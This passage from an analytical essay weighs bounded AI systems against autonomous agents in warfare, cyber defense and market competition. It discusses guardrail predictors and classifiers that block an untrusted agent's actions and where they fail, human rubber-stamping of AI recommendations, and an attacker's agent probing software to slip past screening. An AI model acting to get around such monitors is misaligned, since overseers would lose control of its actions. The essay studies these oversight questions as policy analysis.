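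A company may also keep a person for the wrong reason, to take the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest person can protect the system and its maker, even if that person had little control. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them unprepared.

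The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona partly fits this description. The car's software failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Investigators criticized both the driver and Uber, which had done little to check that its drivers stayed alert. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Although the driver took the criminal blame, Uber paid a settlement to the pedestrian's relatives.

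A human supervisor doesn't always protect the company from liability, either. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one third at fault for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The jury assigned the other two thirds to the driver and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Verdicts like this make nominal supervision expensive. A travel company that gives its clerks three seconds to approve each booking might have to explain to a court how they were supposed to catch errors in that time.

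## Does war force weapons to become autonomous?

Pessimists about bounded systems often point to war because an army that reacts too slowly may not get a second chance, whereas a court can punish a company for careless supervision after the event. They argue that if one side removes human control from its weapons, the other has to follow or lose. The argument rests on three separate pressures: jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator, fast missiles leave too little time for a human decision, and large numbers of drones need more pilots than an army can train.

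### When the radio link fails

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine using video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, so a jammer can cut the pilot off by flooding the same frequencies with noise. Jamming tends to be strongest near the vehicle it protects, so the picture often disappears in the last few hundred meters of the flight. Engineers have responded by automating parts of the pilot's job on board the drone, or by replacing the radio link with a cable.

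| Design | Who chooses the target | Who steers the final approach | When the drone can lose radio contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Pilot | Pilot | Never |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Once the pilot has marked the target |
| Automatic target selection | Software, from kinds of target that people specify | Software | From launch |
| Fiber-optic control | Pilot | Pilot | It uses no radio |

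With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps it in the center of the image and steers the drone toward it. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and locks on from 500 meters away steers itself for 18 seconds. The pilot chose the target but cannot call off the attack without a link, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle. Automatic target selection gives software much more control. People choose an area and the kinds of target, such as tanks or radars, and the software searches for a match and attacks it.

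Terminal guidance seems to help a lot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that it raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs 6.7 drones per hit without guidance and 1.3 with it. If a plain drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. Such figures come largely from Ukrainian soldiers and developers rather than a controlled trial, and the developers sell guidance systems.

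Few drones had this technology at first. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones bought in 2024, when Ukraine made around two million drones of all kinds. In 2025 Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, enough for less than 1% of the small drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Current numbers are probably higher.

Much of Ukraine's National Guard has solved the jamming problem without making its drones more autonomous. It uses fiber-optic drones, which send video and receive commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind them, often for 10 or 20 kilometers. These now make up 70% of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. The figure covers only one of Ukraine's forces, but it is direct evidence that troops under heavy jamming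 can choose to restore human control. The cable adds weight, can snag on trees and doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed.

A cable also can't reach a refinery 1,000 kilometers away, so long-range weapons need alternatives. One is better satellite navigation equipment. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the improved accuracy of Russian guided bombs in 2026 to such equipment. These bombs still fly to coordinates that a person selected.

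Another answer is to let the weapon navigate and, in some cases, find its target by itself. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The claim draws on research by Ukrainian investigators, and it does not show how often Russia uses these designs without an operator. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, describes AI that helps drones navigate, recognize targets and correct their routes under jamming, but finds that it cannot yet fully replace the operator.

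Jamming is therefore a strong reason to automate navigation and the last few seconds of flight. It is a reason to automate target selection only when the target is moving, a cable can't reach it, and every radio link fails before a person can mark it.

### How many seconds does a ship have?

Speed puts more pressure on human approval than jamming does, because better communications cannot create more time. A ship's radar can't see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With the radar *h₁* meters above the water and the missile *h₂* meters above it, the distance in kilometers is about

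d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

For a radar 20 meters above the sea and a missile 5 meters above it, this gives 27.6 kilometers. Suppose the radar needs 8 seconds to confirm a detection, and the ship's interceptors average 900 meters per second and must meet the missile at least 5 kilometers from the ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 seconds | 39 seconds |
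| Time left to decide on launching an interceptor | 62 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Time spent in the last 1.5 kilometers | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

An officer with 62 seconds can check that the object isn't a friendly aircraft and approve a launch. A trained officer might do both in 19 seconds, but four missiles arriving together would leave less than five seconds for each. In the last 1.5 kilometers, where only a gun can still stop the missile, nobody could aim and approve each burst.

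Navies automated this job decades ago. The Phalanx gun, which entered US service in 1980, has its own radar and fires 75 rounds a second. In automatic mode it searches for objects, uses their speed and direction to determine whether they threaten the ship, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its bullets. Armies use a land version to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, which may be in the air for less than half a minute.

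Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers, connects radars to longer-range interceptors. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that crews can require approval for every launch or let the system fire by itself at anything that meets criteria they set in advance, such as speed, altitude and heading. Even in the most automatic mode, a person can stop it.

That person is on the loop, but can hardly stop Phalanx in time with two seconds left. The crew mainly controls the system by setting its criteria and deciding when to switch it to automatic, much as trading firms keep control by setting loss limits in advance. Keeping it off can also be fatal. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

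Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, makes a similar argument about Golden Dome, a planned missile shield partly based in space. In his hypothetical example, reported by SecurityWeek, the US has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which a human operator might be unable to distinguish by eye. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might have to distinguish a missile from a decoy and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory.

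The ship in Michael's example has almost exactly ninety seconds to stop the slower missile. The interception is technically much harder, but the decisions are just as narrow. The system has to classify an object and then choose from a short list of weapons. The example is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but it does little to support using a general agent, which would have abilities the job doesn't need.

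### One pilot per drone

Flying many drones by hand takes many pilots, even when the radio works and there is plenty of time. Kryzhanivska reported in August that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wanted to increase long-range drone strikes on Russia from more than 300 drones a day to 1,000. If each flew for nine hours under a pilot's control, Ukraine would need over 1,100 pilots working eight-hour shifts. But a drone attacking a refinery can follow a route that planners load before launch, so an autopilot can replace all those pilots while people still choose every target.

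Small drones that hunt moving vehicles are a harder case. Suppose a unit needs 100 hits a day and each pilot can fly ten missions a day. At a 15% hit rate the unit needs 67 pilots, but if terminal guidance raises the rate to 75%, it needs only 14. The guidance can relieve a shortage of pilots without changing who chooses the targets.

The next step is for one person to supervise a group of drones that fly themselves and send back pictures of possible targets. If the supervisor takes 15 seconds to examine each picture, they can judge 240 an hour. Flying takes far more human time than approving targets, so an army can automate the flying first, as robotaxi companies did when they replaced drivers with remote staff.

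A person approving 240 targets an hour may not really examine them. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed this and said that analysts examine targets independently. If the report is right, the officers' authority over each strike was largely formal. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more often as a session went on, which suggests how this happens.

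Large attacks also strain the defender. On August 28, according to Kryzhanivska, Russia attacked with seven missile drones and 96 strike drones, about 70% of them jet-powered. *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine shoots down 55% of Russia's jet drones. At that rate, about 30 jet drones from an attack of that size would get through. The 55% rate measures Ukraine's whole air defense, so it doesn't show how much AI contributes. The article also reports Zelensky's claim that internal Russian documents show plans to spend heavily on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, a sum its headline puts at $12 billion.

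*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine developed interceptor drones in response. If a pilot has to steer each interceptor, a defender needs dozens of pilots in the right places at the same time. Automating interceptors is also less dangerous than automating attacks on ground targets, because an interceptor's intended target has nobody on board.

### Automatic weapons and general agents

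In automatic mode, Phalanx takes lethal action without approval, so it is not strictly a bounded system. It is not much of an autonomous agent either, because it follows a fixed procedure with one gun and cannot plan how to achieve a broad goal such as "protect the fleet". In terms of LawZero's three pillars, it has very dangerous affordances, almost no intelligence, and a goal that covers only the next few seconds.

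The three pressures mostly favor more machines of this kind. They count against requiring people to approve every consequential action, but they don't show that armies need systems with open-ended goals. An interceptor, for example, would gain little from being able to write software or negotiate.

Militaries are more likely to use general AI models for planning. In a public statement on February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. Planning could become a race for speed. If AI produces a plan in five minutes and a general takes an hour to review it, an enemy who skips the review plans 13 times as fast.

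But Amdahl's law applies to armies too. If the troops then need a day to get into position, skipping the review makes the whole operation only about 4% faster. Skipping it would help much more in cyber operations, where no troops have to move, or with drones already in the air. Pessimists can reasonably expect such operations to become a larger share of warfare.

### Why commanders hold back

Armies have their own reasons to keep people involved, and the most important is probably the risk of friendly fire. Suppose an automatic system mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. On a day with 2,000 friendly flights and one missile, it will fire at about two friendly aircraft. In a battle with five friendly flights and 40 missiles, it will almost certainly fire at none. Crews change modes because automatic fire can be too dangerous in the first situation and necessary in the second.

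In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Human judgment also fails, as it did in 1988 when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the airliner was descending toward them, although their Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

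Commanders also want weapons that stop when ordered, but they can't call off a drone that has lost contact, even after a ceasefire. A drone that chooses its own target may also be wasted on an inflatable decoy. The danger is greatest when an automatic response could start or widen a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Automatically shooting at an incoming missile is much less likely to start or widen a war than automatically retaliating, though a rival might still mistake a sudden launch of interceptors for an attack.

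The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. They don't explicitly require a person to approve each shot. But a commander who sends a weapon to search a town for several hours can't easily predict what it will find, so the legal risk grows with the area the weapon covers and the time it operates without supervision.

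### What governments have agreed

US policy already treats defensive weapons differently. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean approving each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they don't select people as targets.

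The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo sets a goal for the command to start operating by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if it doesn't.

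The command's name suggests more autonomy than its plan does. The command is meant to unite the military's scattered drone programs, and its mission statement emphasizes building cheap unmanned equipment quickly and "winning the cost exchange". Remotely piloted drones would serve that purpose as well as autonomous ones, as long as there were enough pilots.

International rules are at an earlier stage. On November 21, 2026, countries at a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "elaborate" the text by consensus, without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

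Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Because they decide by consensus, any one of them can block the result. Drone warfare can change a lot in two years. Ukraine's National Guard more than tripled its share of fiber-optic drones, probably in less time than that. A narrow rule, such as a ban on weapons that select people as targets without supervision, would leave missile defense and terminal guidance almost untouched, so armies would give up much less than under a ban on all autonomy.

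### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The sharpest dispute so far over limits on military AI began over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

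Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed mainly about who had the right to set the limit on autonomous weapons. In his February statement, Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. He objected to using fully autonomous weapons now, saying that current frontier models were too unreliable and that proper safeguards did not exist. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW.

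Missile defense made the disagreement worse. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Michael asked in December 2025 whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, which would be absurd with 90 seconds left. People familiar with Anthropic's view said it had made an offer on missile defense, and Michael told Pirate Wires that the company was amenable on that point. An exception for defensive systems, like the one in the Pentagon's directive, would have covered this case.

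On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive military contracts. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

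Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor technically enforce its limits on that use. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case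 Next?* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case.

The majority's reasoning shows how a military buyer can see a safety limit as a defect. A commander may fear that software will refuse a task in the middle of a battle, whereas a travel company loses only a little money from a refusal. Yet before the dispute, the limits had done little measurable harm to Claude's performance. Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback on how Claude performed, and Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

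He also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. He later apologized for the message's tone and said the message was out of date (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

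## Can bounded systems defend against autonomous agents?

A common argument against bounded systems is that even if most developers choose them, a criminal gang or a hostile state can release an autonomous agent, and everyone else may then need agents to keep up. Whether they do depends partly on how much time they have. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, but a company defending its computers often has days or weeks. The answer also depends on the part of defense involved. Preparation removes weaknesses before an attack, detection reveals that an attack has begun, and response limits the damage. Response most often has to happen faster than a person can approve it.

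### Finding flaws before attackers do

Much defensive preparation requires no authority over live systems. A model that looks for bugs in a copy of a program can run on its own for weeks and still be a bounded system, as can a model that searches for a mathematical proof.

In October 2026 this kind of search probably prevented many break-ins. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had known about one serious flaw since 2024. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), they left it unfixed because the security team decided by consensus, each possible repair risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

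In 2026 researchers at the startup Calif used AI to build working attacks. The largest web hosts secretly received patches before the public release on October 21. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the secrecy largely held and the expected wave of break-ins did not come. But some attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17.

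Human indecision was the weak point in 2024, but an agent with authority to rewrite PHP might have broken software on millions of sites. The developers mainly lacked evidence that the flaw was serious enough to justify the disruption a fix would cause. A bounded system can supply that evidence by demonstrating a working attack on a test machine.

Verified software can rule out whole classes of attack. In 2009 engineers completed a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is too expensive for most software. AI could make such proofs much cheaper, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small program checks each proof. People would still have to write the right specification.

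Vaccine development also leaves time for human decisions. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorize it until eleven months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Faster trials and more factories would have saved far more time, and people could have approved every step.

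### Changing the standards early

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in the code, so the remedy is to switch to newer standards that use different mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency, selected these standards to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several more years to switch their own systems, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

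People can direct this work from start to finish. A company lists the programs that use the old methods, decides which ones protect the most sensitive data, tests replacements and installs them over several months. AI can help find the old code and rewrite it, but the company doesn't need the AI to act without approval.

Switching to new cryptography works only if defenders learn of a weakness early enough. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods, but they point out that laboratories outside the US are doing research too. Switching cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and may decrypt later. The new cryptography can also have flaws, as Claude's attack on the experimental signature system HAWK showed.

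### Five days to attack, 43 days to patch

Once a flaw becomes public, defenders have to install the fix before attackers reach them. The table compares several measures of each side's speed. The first comes from Google's researchers, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The second comes from the security company Rapid7, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The last two come from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organizations, as reported by CyberScoop. The catalog is the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used.

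| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch release to first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the catalog | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Median time to patch a listed flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days |
| Share of listed flaws patched fully | 38% (2024) | 26% |

The minus sign means that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available. Faster approval cannot prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists. Against these attacks, defenders can only find the flaw earlier, detect the intruder or limit the damage. The average leaves out flaws that defenders fixed before anyone attacked, and it can hide large differences between the flaws it includes. If attackers used half the flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would be −7 days, but prompt patching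 would still prevent the attacks on the second half.

Slow approval leaves systems open to those later attacks. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion repair records at the security company Qualys. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalog, 35% of the affected installations were still open to attack, up from 27% a year earlier. The median repair still took nine days, less than Verizon's figure because it measures single installations. But the number of affected installations had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Verizon suggested that organizations might be near the limit for any process in which people sort the flaws, schedule the changes and approve them. Qualys sells automated security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

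Approving a patch need not take long. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organization had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. At an hour each, a committee would need 16 hours a year. Approval becomes the weak point when a patch has to wait for a monthly meeting or be approved again for each of 10,000 machines. A company can instead approve the patch once and have ordinary software, with a fixed procedure and no goals of its own, install it on a hundred machines, then on the rest if those keep working.

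CISA has also tried to speed up the most urgent repairs while leaving people in charge. In June 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, as Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Attackers already use these flaws, can exploit them automatically and can gain full control of exposed systems through them. Agencies can defer less serious repairs. The three-day deadline is about a fourteenth of Verizon's median and still gives someone time to read a test report.

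Verizon says AI is shrinking the time defenders have "from months to mere hours", which may be too little for a person to approve each patch. If a window of hours becomes typical, companies will have to let software install urgent patches under standing permission, and people will decide only which kinds of patch qualify.

### What rushed patching cost in November

On November 17, 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to come back up after staff patched the PHP flaws (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Several large banks had outages the same week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked those to botched patches too (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

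The evidence is weaker for other failures that month. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It did not explain what the fix was for, and said AI had not caused the outage. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that senior lawmakers saw rushed patching as a likely contributor to the whole series, while Clayton called the incidents unrelated.

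Human approval evidently did not prevent the failures that patches did cause. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. That person's authority is therefore mostly formal. Replacing them with an agent would not help unless the agent knew what else the patch might break, and Shah thinks the AI may not know that either.

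Removing approval can make failures larger. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late for those machines. Installing it on a small group of computers first would probably have revealed the problem.

How quickly a company should patch a security flaw depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose installing a patch tonight has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage, and a week of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. Testing would save an average of $150,000 in outage losses. If waiting a week also adds a 1% chance of a $50 million break-in, the delay costs $500,000 on average, so the company should patch tonight. If the flaw is so hard to exploit that waiting adds only a 0.1% chance, the delay costs $50,000 on average, and the company should test first.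 A forecasting system can estimate these probabilities and leave the decision to a person.

The work can still be expensive. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, hopes the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies repair their old software. If that happens, the shortage of human attention may be temporary, though AI is helping people write new software that may contain flaws too.

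### Detecting an intruder and responding

A detection system only has to report what it finds, so it can be bounded. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each of the thousand false alarms takes ten minutes to check, a company needs 21 analysts working eight-hour days. If the monitor wrongly flags only one event in 100,000, a single analyst can check all ten in under two hours. Making the monitor more accurate therefore helps more than making it more autonomous.

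Companies also have a lot of room to improve detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. In nearly half of investigations, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outside party. Eliminating a ten-minute human review would barely shorten a two-week delay.

Responding to a break-in can be much more urgent. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that the median time before this transfer fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for any analyst to investigate an alarm. AI need not be the reason for the drop, since the first group increasingly installs the second group's software in advance.

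The most urgent steps are usually simple, such as disconnecting a laptop or locking an account. As in missile defense, software can take them automatically under rules that people set beforehand. Such software goes beyond a strictly bounded system, but it needs only a few permissions and no general plan. A mistaken disconnection might keep one employee from working for a few hours, but shutting down a hospital's patient records could injure someone, so a hospital might require a person to approve it. Restoring systems after an attack generally takes long enough for people to approve the main steps.

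Fixed rules would be less effective against an agent that changed its method whenever a rule stopped it. A travel company could disconnect its whole network while its staff worked out what was happening. A power company might be unable to do that, so it would have the strongest case for a defending agent that can adapt.

### A guardrail for agents

Such a defending agent would itself need limits. Bengio, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, proposes using a non-agentic predictor to reject dangerous inputs or outputs of an untrusted agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability *p* that the action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if *p* is above a threshold. If blocking costs *B* and the harm would cost *L*, blocking is worthwhile when

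p > B/L

If blocking an action costs $10 in delay and the possible harm is $10,000, the guardrail should block it when the probability of harm exceeds 0.1%. For a $10 billion disaster, the threshold is one in a billion. The predictor therefore has to be accurate about very small probabilities, for which past cases provide little evidence. If it cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, the guardrail will either block useful work constantly or let serious dangers through.

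The guardrail also has to assess the combined risk of an agent's actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.09% chance of causing harm, every action falls below a 0.1% threshold, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 59%. The guardrail could avoid this by assessing the whole plan or limiting the total risk of a job. In defense, it also has to account for the harm from doing nothing, since blocking an agent that is about to disconnect an infected server may let the infection spread. People have to decide what counts as harm, and the predictor has to produce its estimate within the seconds available.

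Simpler guardrails already outperform human approval in some settings, as Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code did in the experiment with dangerous commands. But that classifier is not the predictor Bengio proposes, and it still missed some commands.

A guardrail restrains only agents whose operators install it. An AI company can screen every request to the models it hosts, but a criminal who runs a model on their own computers will leave the guardrail out. A potential victim can screen whatever arrives from outside, but an attacker's agent could study a copy of the victim's software for weeks before sending anything the victim could screen.

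### Does an attacker need only one success?

People in security often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. This is roughly true of the initial break-in. If a company has 1,000 machines and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being vulnerable, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is.

But getting into one laptop rarely gives the attacker what they want. Suppose they need 20 further steps to reach the payment system, and each has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm. Their chance of getting there unnoticed is 12%. If better detection raises the chance of an alarm to 20% per step, the attacker's chance falls to about 1%. The defender needs to notice only one of these steps, provided they then respond in time.

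Defenders also have better access to the systems they protect. They can search their own source code before releasing it, test attacks on copies of their systems and read their own logs. Large technology companies can spend more on computing than most criminals, and AI developers can use their strongest models before anyone else, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptography. Because their work is legal, defenders can also hire openly, share discoveries and ask the police to seize an attacker's servers.

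Hostile governments have large budgets as well, and their own police won't stop them. Attackers also lose nothing when their experiments crash somebody else's network, whereas a bank that breaks its own systems with a hasty patch suffers much of the damage.

Most of the defenders' advantages belong to large organizations. The volunteers and small teams who maintain widely used software often can't keep up with the bugs that AI finds. Some programs that reward bug reports, including the one for the data-transfer tool cURL, have closed because of the backlog, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP, as Arghire notes. A small travel company with such a server would gain more from a web host that installs updates than from its own agent.

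## Must safer designs be competitive, or can coordination carry the cost?

Nobody chooses safer AI designs on behalf of every developer, so each decides for itself how much business to give up for safety. According to an EA Forum summary, the computer scientist Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with that cost. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them act as a group. The other is to reduce it, by favoring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Anthropic did something similar to the second when it made its safety classifiers cheaper to run.

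Christiano treats competitive safer designs and coordination as compatible. In a 2019 comment on the forum post *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, he compares AI to cars. Buyers care somewhat about safety, legislators may regulate it, and the few manufacturers might all pay for it if it is cheap enough. But however much people care about safety, they won't drive safe cars if nobody knows how to build them.

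### Two developers and a shared risk

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the two approaches fit together. Two developers each choose whether to sell a bounded system or an autonomous agent. If they make the same choice, each earns $50 million a year. If only one sells agents, it takes $30 million of business from the other, which is the performance cost of the bounded design measured in lost sales. Each developer that sells agents also adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost each company $400 million, so each company's expected loss rises by $20 million a year.

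| One developer's expected profit | Rival sells a bounded system | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a bounded system | $50 million | $0 |
| Sells agents | $60 million | $10 million |

A developer that switches to agents gains $30 million in sales and loses $20 million in expected damage, so it ends up $10 million ahead whatever its rival does. Both therefore switch, and each earns $10 million instead of the $50 million it would have earned if neither had switched. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because each developer ignores the harm its agents do to the other company.

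| Change to the game | Sales gained by switching | Expected damage to itself | Penalty | Net result of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $20 million | $0 | +$10 million |
| Smaller performance cost | $15 million | $20 million | $0 | −$5 million |
| Larger shared risk (8.75 points) | $30 million | $35 million | $0 | −$5 million |
| Penalty for selling agents | $30 million | $20 million | $15 million | −$5 million |

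Any one of these changes is enough to keep both developers on bounded systems, and their effects add up. If engineers reduce the performance cost to $22 million, a penalty of just over $2 million is enough, so lowering the performance cost makes coordination easier.

The larger shared risk deters developers from selling agents only if they believe in it. A developer that thinks its agents add 1 percentage point of risk instead of 8.75 expects that risk to cost it $4 million instead of $35 million, and will sell agents even if the true risk is high.

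Because developers compete year after year, they can also have a reason to hold back even without a law. A developer that switches to autonomous agents gains $10 million in the first year, but once its rival follows, it earns $40 million less in every later year than if both had held back. The prospect of that loss deters switching if each developer can see what the other is doing and a year's lead is not enough to win permanently.

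The game leaves out customers. If agents were worth an extra $100 million a year to them, that gain would exceed the $80 million in expected damage to the two companies, and an agreement to hold back would protect the companies at their customers' expense. Competition law exists partly to stop such agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful coordination between AI companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

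### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-take-all race to build powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

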